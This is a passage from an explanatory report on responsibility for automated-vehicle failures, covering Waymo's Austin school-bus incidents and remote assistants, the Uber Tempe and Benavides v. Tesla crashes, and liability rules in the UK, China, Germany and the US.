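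Markey's office cited the case as a reason to doubt that cars reject dangerous advice, and asked whether the agent held an American driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, so staff in the Philippines did not cause this error. The doubt about bad advice is better founded. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but in Austin the software requested a fact that it could not establish with confidence, so it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

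Waymo's engineers had also decided, in effect, that one agent's "No" was enough to let the car go. They could have required a second agent to confirm the answer, or made the car wait as long as it detected anything resembling a stop arm. Either rule would sometimes delay traffic when there was no bus, but waiting briefly behind a parked van is much less serious than driving past children crossing the road.

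The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the board is also investigating a Waymo that passed another Austin bus on 25 March. On 9 November NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents had occurred after the update. Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A software update may help the cars recognise more buses, but it does not prevent an agent from giving a wrong answer when a car requests help.

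### Taking a fleet off the road

Waymo's managers could also have kept the cars away from the buses. After counting 19 violations, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running during school pickup and drop-off times. The district couldn't require this because Texas law bars local bodies from regulating automated vehicles. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had complied or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request without explaining why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

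Waymo also paused service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because its cars were entering flooded streets. It paused motorway rides as well, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars whose software had failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, 2026).

The problem returned after the corrections. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a Californian motorway, and a day later another tried to get past police cars holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways until the company shows it has fixed the fault. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that Waymo then stopped commercial motorway rides in every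 city where it offered them.

Withdrawing a fleet affects every car at once and does not depend on any car requesting help, so it can address failures the software does not detect. But managers and regulators usually act only after several cars have made the same mistake, as they did here.

### What the law requires of remote staff

Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a technical supervisor, who must be a natural person. When a vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must bring itself to a safe stop, propose a manoeuvre and send the data the supervisor needs to judge it. The supervisor does not have to watch the vehicle continuously, but must be able to switch off its automated driving. The implementing ordinance of 2022 required supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree.

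Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a licensed operator has general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys without a "user in charge". The operator must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. An authorised company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and one company may hold both roles. The Act leaves much of the operator's work, including how many vehicles one employee may look after, to regulations. In 2025 the government said it planned to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027.

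Switzerland has permitted driverless vehicles on approved routes since March 2025. An operator monitors the vehicles, interacts with them and talks to passengers if necessary (Züst 2026, *Automated Driving*). The law creates no special civil liability for operators. A victim normally claims from the insurer of the vehicle's keeper. The keeper is strictly liable and may also have to answer for an operator's mistakes. But operators can commit criminal offences under the Swiss rules.

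The companies and people involved divide the work roughly as follows:

| Place | Person who intervenes | Operator or keeper | Manufacturer or developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Judges proposed manoeuvres, switches the system off, contacts passengers after a stop | Maintains the vehicle and ensures that someone performs the supervisor's tasks | Proves that the vehicle and its radio link are secure, assesses risks, offers training |
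| United Kingdom | Has no separate statutory role | Detects and responds to problems during the journey | Answers for the way the vehicle drives |
| Switzerland | Monitors vehicles and communicates with passengers | Insures the vehicle and bears strict liability | Answers for defects, including those in its software |
| California | Completes the required training | Usually the permit holder, which answers calls from the emergency services | Holds the permit and answers to the DMV |

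In California the same company often fills the last two columns, because a company that installs driving technology in another firm's car counts as a manufacturer under state law. Waymo is therefore the responsible manufacturer, even though Jaguar built the car that passed the bus in Austin. Zoox wrote to Markey that its training follows the DMV's rules for remote staff. Nuro wrote that the DMV reviews Nuro's California remote assistants and adds them to the company's permits.

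California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced a wider set of rules on 28 April. Companies must answer calls from the emergency services within 30 seconds, and officials can order vehicles out of an area electronically, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* records that the emergency-response duties have applied since 1 July. These rules let a police officer reach someone quickly, but whoever answers must also be able to move the car.

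Texas traffic law treats the owner of the automated driving system as the vehicle's operator. No federal standard governs remote staff, so Markey has called for federal oversight. However, NHTSA attached training and reporting conditions to the exemption under which Zoox runs its vehicles.

The EU separates advice from driving more clearly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) allows a remote intervention operator to request a stop, confirm a manoeuvre the stationary vehicle proposes or, after an emergency stop, ask it to move at up to 6 km/h, but the operator "shall not drive" it. Tesla's form of remote driving would break this rule as adopted in 2022, though the Commission has since amended the regulation.

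### Do remote staff keep humans in control?

Remote assistants do not spend hours watching software that rarely fails, which is the supervising driver's main problem. They handle one request after another, are trained for each type, and the car can often wait for them. Waymo checks samples of their work and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. Assigning one person to watch each car continuously would bring back the vigilance problem and add a network delay.

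A remote assistant sees less than a driver and has only seconds to understand a scene that someone in the car would have watched develop. Fatigue still matters, and Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, although they take breaks and can report that they are tired. Companies may also encourage haste. Waymo measures both how long its agents take and whether they are correct, and Motional measures how long staff take to resolve a request. An agent who waits for a clearer view of a bus would do worse on time, even if waiting prevented an error.

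A more basic limitation is that a remote assistant can help only when the car sends a request. If the software mistakes a construction zone for open road, an attentive Level 2 driver may notice the error, but a remote assistant will never see it because the car won't ask for help. The engineers who decide when the car must send a request therefore have more control than the assistants who respond to it.

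The same engineers decide what the agent sees and how the car acts on the answer. In Austin, the agent who replied "No" may not have known that this would send the car past the bus. If so, it would be unfair to put all the blame on the agent, who may be another example of Elish's moral crumple zone. The tracing condition requires somebody who understood the consequences, most likely whoever designed the prompt.

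A second agent would reduce errors, although a glare-filled image could mislead both. Waymo could measure the benefit by sending recorded school-bus scenes to pairs of agents, since it already has the recordings and the correct answers.

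## How have investigators and juries divided blame between drivers and companies?

The NTSB has not yet determined why the Waymo car passed the school bus in Austin. Two older crashes have already been through formal proceedings, one through a safety investigation and a criminal court, the other through a civil trial. In both, the person in the driver's seat was looking away and the car failed to stop, although its sensors had detected someone ahead.

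### Tempe, 18 March 2018

Just before ten at night, a Volvo XC90 travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with its own experimental automated driving system. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, was alone in the car to supervise the software and take over in an emergency.

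NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from data that Uber supplied:

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Predicted movement and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
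| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and driving along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the Volvo's lane; the car plans to steer round it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the Volvo's path; emergency, but the software suppresses braking |
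| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gently |

Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. To work out where an object is heading, it needed at least two positions of the same object, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at times *t*₁ and *t*₂:

velocity = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

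Each time the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions and treated her as either stationary or moving with the traffic in her lane. Because she was walking across the road, neither prediction placed her in front of the Volvo until she was almost there.

Uber had also not programmed the software to expect people to cross away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only if it had consistently recognised the person as a pedestrian. Uber knew about the hazard and relied on the operator to deal with it. It used motorised dummies to train operators to look out for jaywalkers, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Like the imaginary car that brakes for the stripes of a crossing instead of for people, the software failed the tracking condition.

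#### Why the car did not brake

Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. Because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason, the software delayed emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If braking within the limits could still prevent a crash after that second, the car braked. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

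When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and, judging by its recorded speeds, was about 22 metres from Herzberg. Its stopping distance, *v*² / (2*a*), was 27 metres at Uber's braking limit of 7 metres per second squared, and 21 metres at the 9 metres per second squared that Tempe police found the car could achieve on that road. Because brakes take time to reach full force, even the harder braking would probably not quite have stopped the car in time, but it would have made the impact much less severe. When the system's one-second suppression of braking ended, the car was less than 4 metres from her.

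The car had Volvo's own emergency braking system, which could recognise pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo had made this arrangement possible. Both companies said the systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. The car missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling slightly faster than 43 mph, the highest speed at which the pedestrian function was designed to work. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reconstructed the crash on a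 track with the same model and a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

By December 2018 Uber and Volvo had solved both technical problems. Uber changed its radar frequency, and the two companies settled which system's braking commands should take priority. This weakens the argument based on incompatibility because, although the problems were real, the companies could have solved them before putting the cars on public roads.

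#### The operator and her employer

While the car was moving on public roads, Vasquez spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and happened about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. Her final glance began about 6 seconds before the crash and lasted 5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start acting to prevent the crash.

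Streaming service records showed that a television programme played on Vasquez's account throughout the journey. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet had recorded no input from her at that time. Her lawyers later said that she had been reading a staff messaging program on a work phone on her knee while the programme played on her own phone on the passenger seat. She was not watching the road in any of these versions. If the lawyers were right, though, some of the distraction came from her employer.

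Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training and driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Uber prohibited phones at the wheel and could dismiss operators who used them. The company had a camera pointed at every operator but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings, and Uber had given her a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

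Until the autumn of 2017, a second employee sat beside the operator to note unusual events. Uber then gave both jobs to one person so it could run more cars. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager, and its head of operations also did that job. Nobody at Uber seems to have connected these decisions with a finding psychologists had known for decades, that people pay less attention when they monitor reliable automation.

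### Who answered for Herzberg's death?

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to counter complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing of the road, possibly while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. But 11 of its 19 findings concern Uber's design, staffing or safety management, and only two concern Vasquez's inattention. The NTSB addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations.

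Prosecutors, however, did not hold Uber criminally liable. The Maricopa County Attorney's Office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the decision about charges to neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019), Yavapai's county attorney, replied on 4 March 2019 that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She gave no reasons and wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its findings on Uber's safety culture. She returned the rest of the case to Maricopa County and recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

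Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer had asked for six months without supervision, arguing that a crash was bound to happen eventually with no second employee in the car. *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (Billeaud, 2023) reports that the prosecutor told the judge Vasquez "had one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Watching the road was the operator's only job until Uber removed the second employee. Operators then also had to record events on the tablet, which required them to look away from the road, though Vasquez was not doing so when the car hit Herzberg.

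No court examined Uber's part in detail. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and ended its tests in Arizona. Vasquez's plea meant that the evidence was never contested at a criminal trial.

The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classifies Uber's test car as Level 3 and asks whether anyone could be expected to respond instantly in that situation. The NTSB, however, said that Uber intended the system for Level 4, and its operators had to watch the road throughout the test. Vasquez's duties were therefore closer to a Level 2 driver's. This makes her inattention harder to excuse than a Level 3 driver's would be, and Uber's reliance on one unmonitored person harder to defend.

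### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Electrek puts the speed at roughly 62 mph, while Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a summary for law students, puts it at 65. Quimbee adds that the system had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the pedestrians.

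McGee settled separately with the victims, who then took Tesla to trial in a federal court in Miami. They argued that the car's design was defective because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for and did too little to check that they were paying attention. They also argued that Tesla had failed to warn drivers adequately about the system's limits while encouraging them in its publicity to trust it. McGee said he had expected the car to warn him and brake if there was something in front of it.

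Tesla answered that McGee alone had caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he had accepted responsibility. Tesla also said that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash. That may well be true of braking in the last seconds, but a system designed to refuse to work on country roads, or to notice sooner when drivers stopped watching, might have kept McGee from relying on it there.

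In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensatory damages at 129 million dollars, of which Tesla had to pay its 33 per cent share, and added 200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone:

0.33 × 129 million + 200 million = about 243 million dollars

#### The vehicle data

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding or losing data that the car had recorded around the time of the crash. Their forensic expert recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had not known the data existed. In October 2025, Judge Beth Bloom sanctioned Tesla over its conduct in the case, which she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to Electrek. Without the recovered data, the jury would have had to rely more on Tesla's account of what its car had detected. The defendant in such a case usually has the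 best records, and an injured person may lack the money to challenge them.

#### After the verdict

Tesla asked Bloom to set the verdict aside. On 20 February 2026 she refused, finding that the evidence "more than supported" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending there.

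Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies object that the verdict would oblige carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry. Juries could force expensive equipment on every carmaker if each new safeguard became a legal duty as soon as one company offered it. However, NHTSA has described Tesla as an industry outlier, which suggests that the company had fallen behind its competitors at least on driver monitoring. That assessment came five years after the crash, so it is weak evidence of what was normal in 2019.

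The punitive damages are the more vulnerable part of the award. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Courts often compare punitive with compensatory damages, and the $200 million in punitive damages is about 1.6 times the victims' total compensatory damages but 4.7 times Tesla's share of them. However, Musk's remark about drivers tuning out Autopilot's warnings came more than two years before the crash, so a jury could reasonably conclude that Tesla knew about the danger and did too little about it.

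Two California juries found for Tesla in other Autopilot cases in 2023. In September 2025, a few weeks after the Florida verdict, Tesla settled a suit over the death of a 15-year-old boy in another 2019 crash, in California. The settlement does not show how a jury would have divided the fault.

### What each process could see

The prosecutors in Arizona, the NTSB and the jurors in Florida had different questions to answer, and this shaped what they looked for.

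| | Criminal prosecution in Arizona | NTSB investigation | Civil trial in Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did this defendant commit a crime? | What caused the crash, and how can others prevent the next one? | Did Tesla's product cause the harm, and how much must Tesla pay? |
| Strongest evidence | Cabin video and phone records | Sensor data, company policies, interviews, simulations | Vehicle data, expert witnesses, testimony |
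| Possible result | Punishment | Recommendations | Damages |

Vasquez's conduct was easy to prove because a camera had filmed it. Uber's decisions involved engineers, managers and supervisors over many months, and no recording showed any of them doing something obviously criminal. California prosecutors also pursued the driver in 2022, when they charged a Tesla motorist with vehicular manslaughter over a 2019 crash that killed two people. It was believed to be the first felony case against a motorist using a partially automated system.

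The NTSB could investigate Uber as a whole, and the company took part in the inquiry along with Volvo and Arizona's transport department. But the NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law bars its report from evidence in civil suits for damages. The term "probable cause" also puts the emphasis on whoever acted last. Probably most newspaper readers learnt that the safety operator caused Herzberg's death, and few read the findings about Uber's staffing.

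The Florida jury could hold the driver and the company responsible at once, which neither process in Arizona did as directly. Jurors do not publish their reasons, so engineers cannot tell how much of Tesla's 33 per cent was due to the monitoring, the roads on which Autopilot worked or the advertising. Each party's share also depends on how much fault the jury assigns to the other. If McGee had also been drunk and the jury had therefore put 90 per cent of the fault on him, Tesla's share of the compensatory damages would have fallen from about 43 million dollars to 13 million, although the car would have been the same. Moral responsibility does not have to add up to 100 per cent, so a manufacturer may be fully to blame for making it easy to ignore the road even if the driver is fully to blame for ignoring it.

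Suppliers received little attention in either case. Velodyne made the Uber car's lidar, which detected Herzberg more than 5 seconds before the crash, and the car reported no sensor failure. The NTSB made no recommendations to Velodyne or to Volvo, although Volvo had let Uber switch off the emergency braking. Volvo was in effect a supplier to Uber for this car. It knew what its braking system could do, and it could have refused to help unless the radar and brake problems were solved. The question of supplier blame did not arise in the Florida case because Tesla had built both the car and the driving software. The jury divided the fault between Tesla and McGee only.

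### How do ordinary people share out blame?

Psychologists have used hypothetical crashes to test how people assign blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about a pedestrian killed by a car with two drivers, one driving and the other able to intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but if both did, they blamed the machine less. The researchers concluded that the public may react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and that those faults could therefore be poorly regulated if safety standards are left to juries.

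The Florida jury's split of fault between driver and company resembles this result, but one verdict cannot confirm it. McGee was searching for a phone while driving over 60 mph, and an unbiased jury might have given him two-thirds of the fault. The jurors also awarded punitive damages, which hardly suggests that they underreacted to Tesla's part in the crash.

*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (Yamazoe and Yamaguchi, 2026) summarises other studies, whose findings are mixed. Zhai and colleagues found that people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose, partly because the humans seemed to have less control. Li and colleagues found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an automated car caused a crash than when a human driver did. Another study found that people still blamed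 the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they thought the occupants should have foreseen the harm.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi surveyed 34 staff at one fire station in Himeji, Japan, about a future self-driving ambulance whose crew would not need to touch the wheel or pedals. For a crash on a non-emergency journey, 21 said the crew on board would be most responsible, eight chose the driving system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For emergency journeys, the numbers were 19, nine and six. Thirty gave the same answer both times. The 18 who chose the crew in both cases gave them about 85 per cent of the responsibility on average.

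This result is striking for a vehicle whose crew might be treating a patient in the back. But the sample is very small, and the respondents were judging their own profession, whose members may take pride in accepting responsibility. The questionnaire also combined the system and its manufacturer in one answer, so it cannot show whether people distinguish a company from its software, let alone a carmaker from a supplier.

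Experiments of this kind can show whom people are likely to blame, which can help a manufacturer decide how much to protect its users from unfair accusations, but they cannot show who deserves the blame. Participants usually read a short description with the facts already settled, whereas in Tempe the NTSB took 20 months to establish that the software had discarded Herzberg's earlier positions. Even if most people hold an ambulance crew responsible, the crew is no more able to prevent the crash. One respondent in Himeji wrote that they would not use automated driving at all if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving.

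## Whom does the law make answerable, and for what?

The police can fine a motorist who drives through a red light, but when an automated driving system does it, the law has to specify who is responsible. That could be the owner, the carmaker, the developer or the person in the driver's seat. A separate branch of law decides who compensates people injured by a defective product. Either kind of liability can arise without the other, because a car can break a traffic rule without hurting anyone, or kill someone through a defect while obeying every rule. The United Kingdom has passed new rules on driving and China is drafting some, while the European Union has rewritten its law on defective products.

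### The United Kingdom puts a company in the driver's place

To pass the first test in the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car must have a feature that lets it travel autonomously, and it must be able to do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the car and nobody is monitoring it or the road in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 system fails however well it drives, because its driver has to watch the road. A Level 3 system can pass for the places and circumstances listed in its authorisation.

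The transport secretary judges safety against a statement of principles, which must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk or half asleep. The risk of breaking a traffic rule need only be "acceptably low".

Every authorised car must have an authorised self-driving entity at all times, and a public register names it. The entity may be the manufacturer, the developer or a partnership of the two, according to *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*, a summary by the law firm Slaughter and May. A carmaker that buys its driving software can therefore agree with the developer which of them will answer to the government. The entity must meet the same tests of repute, finances and competence as a licensed operator.

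The entity's main duty continues after the car is sold. It has general responsibility for ensuring that the car goes on passing the test, so a software update that worsens the braking is its problem even if the original version was excellent. Where the car can issue a takeover request, which the Act calls a transition demand, regulations must also ensure that

- anyone who may legally sit in charge can perceive it, including people with disabilities;
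- the person has enough time to prepare and take over;
- the car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime, and signals when the time is up;
- the car copes safely if nobody takes over.

The Act sets no number of seconds, unlike UN Regulation No. 157.

#### What the person in the seat need not answer for

A "user in charge" is someone who is in the car and able to control it, but is not doing so because an authorised feature is on. If the car speeds while he reads, he commits no offence. If the system hands control back to him when the car is already in the wrong lane, he is also not guilty of the resulting offence, unless his own driving then falls below that of a careful and competent driver.

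This does not help the driver who takes the wheel after seven seconds and, three seconds later, changes lanes into a motorcycle he has not noticed. The system worked as it should, and he made the lane change himself. Prosecutors would ask whether he drove as carefully as one could expect in the circumstances, and a court would have to decide how much allowance to make for his having watched the road for only three seconds.

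The immunity covers only how the car is driven. A user in charge who is drunk or has no licence still breaks the law, because the Act treats him as the driver for every other purpose. He is also responsible for unpaid tolls, where the car is parked once he chooses to leave it, and offences that follow if he tampers with the car so that the system runs outside its authorised conditions. If the government withdraws an authorisation and he could not reasonably have known, he keeps his immunity.

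The most important limit concerns missed takeover requests. Once the transition period ends, the user in charge can be guilty of offences again, even if he has not touched the wheel, unless the offence results from the car's failure to deal safely with his lack of response. Suppose he sleeps through a request and the car stops just beyond a blind bend, although it could have reached a lay-by. If that breaches the authorisation requirements, he is not guilty of the obstruction, and the government can act against the self-driving entity. If the car met the requirements and still blocked the road, he may be guilty.

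As part of his defence, he must also prove that he was the user in charge and that the transition period had not ended. If he argues that the car coped badly, he only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. This is a fair split, but much of the evidence will be in data the company holds.

#### What can happen to the company

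A car commits a traffic infraction if it does something that would make a human driver guilty of an offence or liable to a penalty charge. Since software has no state of mind, the authorities must apply this test as if they could prove nothing about what the driver was thinking. After a single infraction, the minister can order corrective action, impose a fine, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. She can also order the company to make amends to road users for loss or "annoyance". She can suspend the authorisation on suspicion alone while she investigates. Regulations have yet to set the maximum fine and may tie it to the company's turnover.

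The Act's most severe penalties are for giving the government false or misleading safety information, or withholding information it requires. These offences carry up to five years in prison, or up to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Because a company cannot be imprisoned, the Act also makes individuals liable. Regulations may require the company to nominate a consenting person to be responsible for the information. If the company then commits the basic offence, the nominee also commits it unless they took all reasonable precautions. A senior manager who consented to or connived in the offence also commits it.

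The nominee comes closer than anyone else in the Act to satisfying the tracing condition, because he knows in advance that others may blame him. But he is answerable only for the information, not the engineering. An engineer who picks a poor braking threshold commits no offence under these provisions if the company reports it honestly.

Investigators can also demand that the company produce a particular person for questioning, even one who lives abroad. The demand can cover anyone who does or has done paid work for the company "in whatever capacity", which plainly includes former employees and contractors. It is less clear that this includes an engineer employed only by the software supplier, who may be the one who knows why the car behaved as it did.

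Ministers may also reserve certain words and symbols for authorised vehicles. If a business uses a reserved term to sell any other car to people in Great Britain, those involved risk up to two years in prison. A publisher that only carried another company's advertisement, and had no reason to suspect an offence, has a defence, but a dealer who supplies the car cannot use it. Unlike California's case against Tesla, these rules would settle before a car goes on sale whether its name is allowed.

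#### What is in force

Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if a car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer pays the victim and can then reclaim the money from whoever was responsible. The victim does not have to find out whether the camera or the software failed.

The newer scheme is mostly not yet in operation. The rules on users in charge did not take effect when the 2024 Act became law. No car can be authorised until both Houses of Parliament have approved the safety principles, so no driver can yet claim the immunity. Carrilho writes in a summary for the website Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026, that the secondary legislation is still to come and that implementation is targeted for 2027.

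### China's draft and the word "handle"

China's legislature began its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. The draft has 170 articles, according to Global Times, and a separate chapter on automated vehicles. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the manufacturer or importer is responsible for handling violations that occur while automated driving is on. When it is off, or when the car has only driver assistance, the ordinary rules apply to the driver. Xinhua reports that 70.5 per cent of passenger vehicles this year, presumably new ones, have Level 2 driver assistance, so the draft would change little for most Chinese motorists.

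The Chinese verb is the one that traffic law uses for a motorist caught by a camera, who receives a notice, may object or ask for a hearing, and pays the fine. Under the draft, the manufacturer would go through this process instead. A driver or owner pays between 50 and 200 yuan (roughly 7 to 29 dollars) for an ordinary violation, and up to 500 yuan in serious cases. If manufacturers paid on the same scale, a thousand ordinary violations would cost at most 200,000 yuan (about 29,000 dollars), a negligible sum for a carmaker. Other penalties in the draft, such as suspending a driving licence or detaining the offender, make no sense for a company. The draft leaves the details to the Ministry of Public Security.

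Under another article, regulators can order the manufacturer to suspend an automated driving function if it endangers road safety, and can ban its use or require a recall. The manufacturer must also prevent the function from switching on outside the conditions it was designed for, and the car must pass a test of compliance with traffic rules before it can go on sale.

A manufacturer that believes a violation had nothing to do with automated driving has to prove it. This seems right, because the manufacturer has the data. In Britain the person in the seat must prove that he was the user in charge, which is probably harder for him than disproving it would be for the company.

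#### Violations and accidents

The draft's article on automated vehicles covers only violations, though some press reports claimed more. Yicai Global's *China Revises Its Road Traffic Safety Law to Include Self-Driving* (2026) reported that the manufacturer would be responsible if an accident occurred with the automated driving function on. According to Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026), Zheng Fei, a law professor who advised the government on these provisions, said they do not fully address compensation, product liability or criminal liability.

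The draft's general rules on compensation would still apply. After a collision with a pedestrian who was not at fault, "the motor vehicle party" pays. If that party was not at fault, it pays no more than 10 per cent. The draft does not explain who this party is when nobody was driving. It could be the owner, the person in the seat or the manufacturer. Another article makes producers and sellers liable for crashes that a defective vehicle causes. Automated cars will need compulsory insurance, but the government has yet to write the rules for it.

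Responsibility during the handover from system to driver is also unsettled. An expert told Yicai Global that the draft does not deal with systems that switch themselves off moments before a crash. If the system switches off one second before the car crosses a red light, the driver is responsible under a literal reading of the draft. China could adopt the five-second window that UN Regulation No. 171 uses for reporting crashes. Zheng also warned that a carmaker might deactivate the system or tamper with it after an accident to avoid liability.

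The special chapter does not mention software developers. A Chinese carmaker that buys its driving system would have to deal with the police itself and recover any cost from the developer by contract.

The legislature published the draft and took comments until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft leaves its starting date blank. Chinese bills normally go through three readings, so the text may still change a good deal. A separate mandatory safety standard for automated vehicles is planned to take effect on 1 July 2027, according to Global Times.

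### Fifty answers in the United States

American states decide who counts as a driver and who pays after a crash, while the federal government regulates the vehicle. Texas treats the owner of the automated driving system as the operator, whereas Florida treats the system itself as the operator while it is engaged. Florida's rule settles whether a driverless car may legally be on the road, but the law must still identify a company to hold responsible, because software cannot pay a fine or account for what happened.

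California regulates the manufacturer directly. Since 1 July 2026, police officers may issue a notice of noncompliance to the company when its automated car breaks a traffic rule, for example by making an illegal U-turn or blocking a junction. According to the National Law Review, the DMV considers these notices when it makes decisions on permits. Because a company can lose its permit, it probably cares more about the notices than about any ordinary fine.

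No federal statute says who must compensate people injured in automated-driving crashes, so they sue under state law. They can argue that the design was defective, that a part such as a sensor was faulty, or that the company gave too little warning of the system's limits, and they can sue several companies at once. Some scholars would replace much of this with a "reasonable computer driver" standard, which no legislature has adopted. The court would ask whether a reasonable human driver would have avoided the crash, much as it does when a person was driving. Nobody would need to examine the code, which would help victims because few can afford the experts to do it. But the comparison is not always straightforward, because software sometimes fails where no human would and avoids crashes that no human could.

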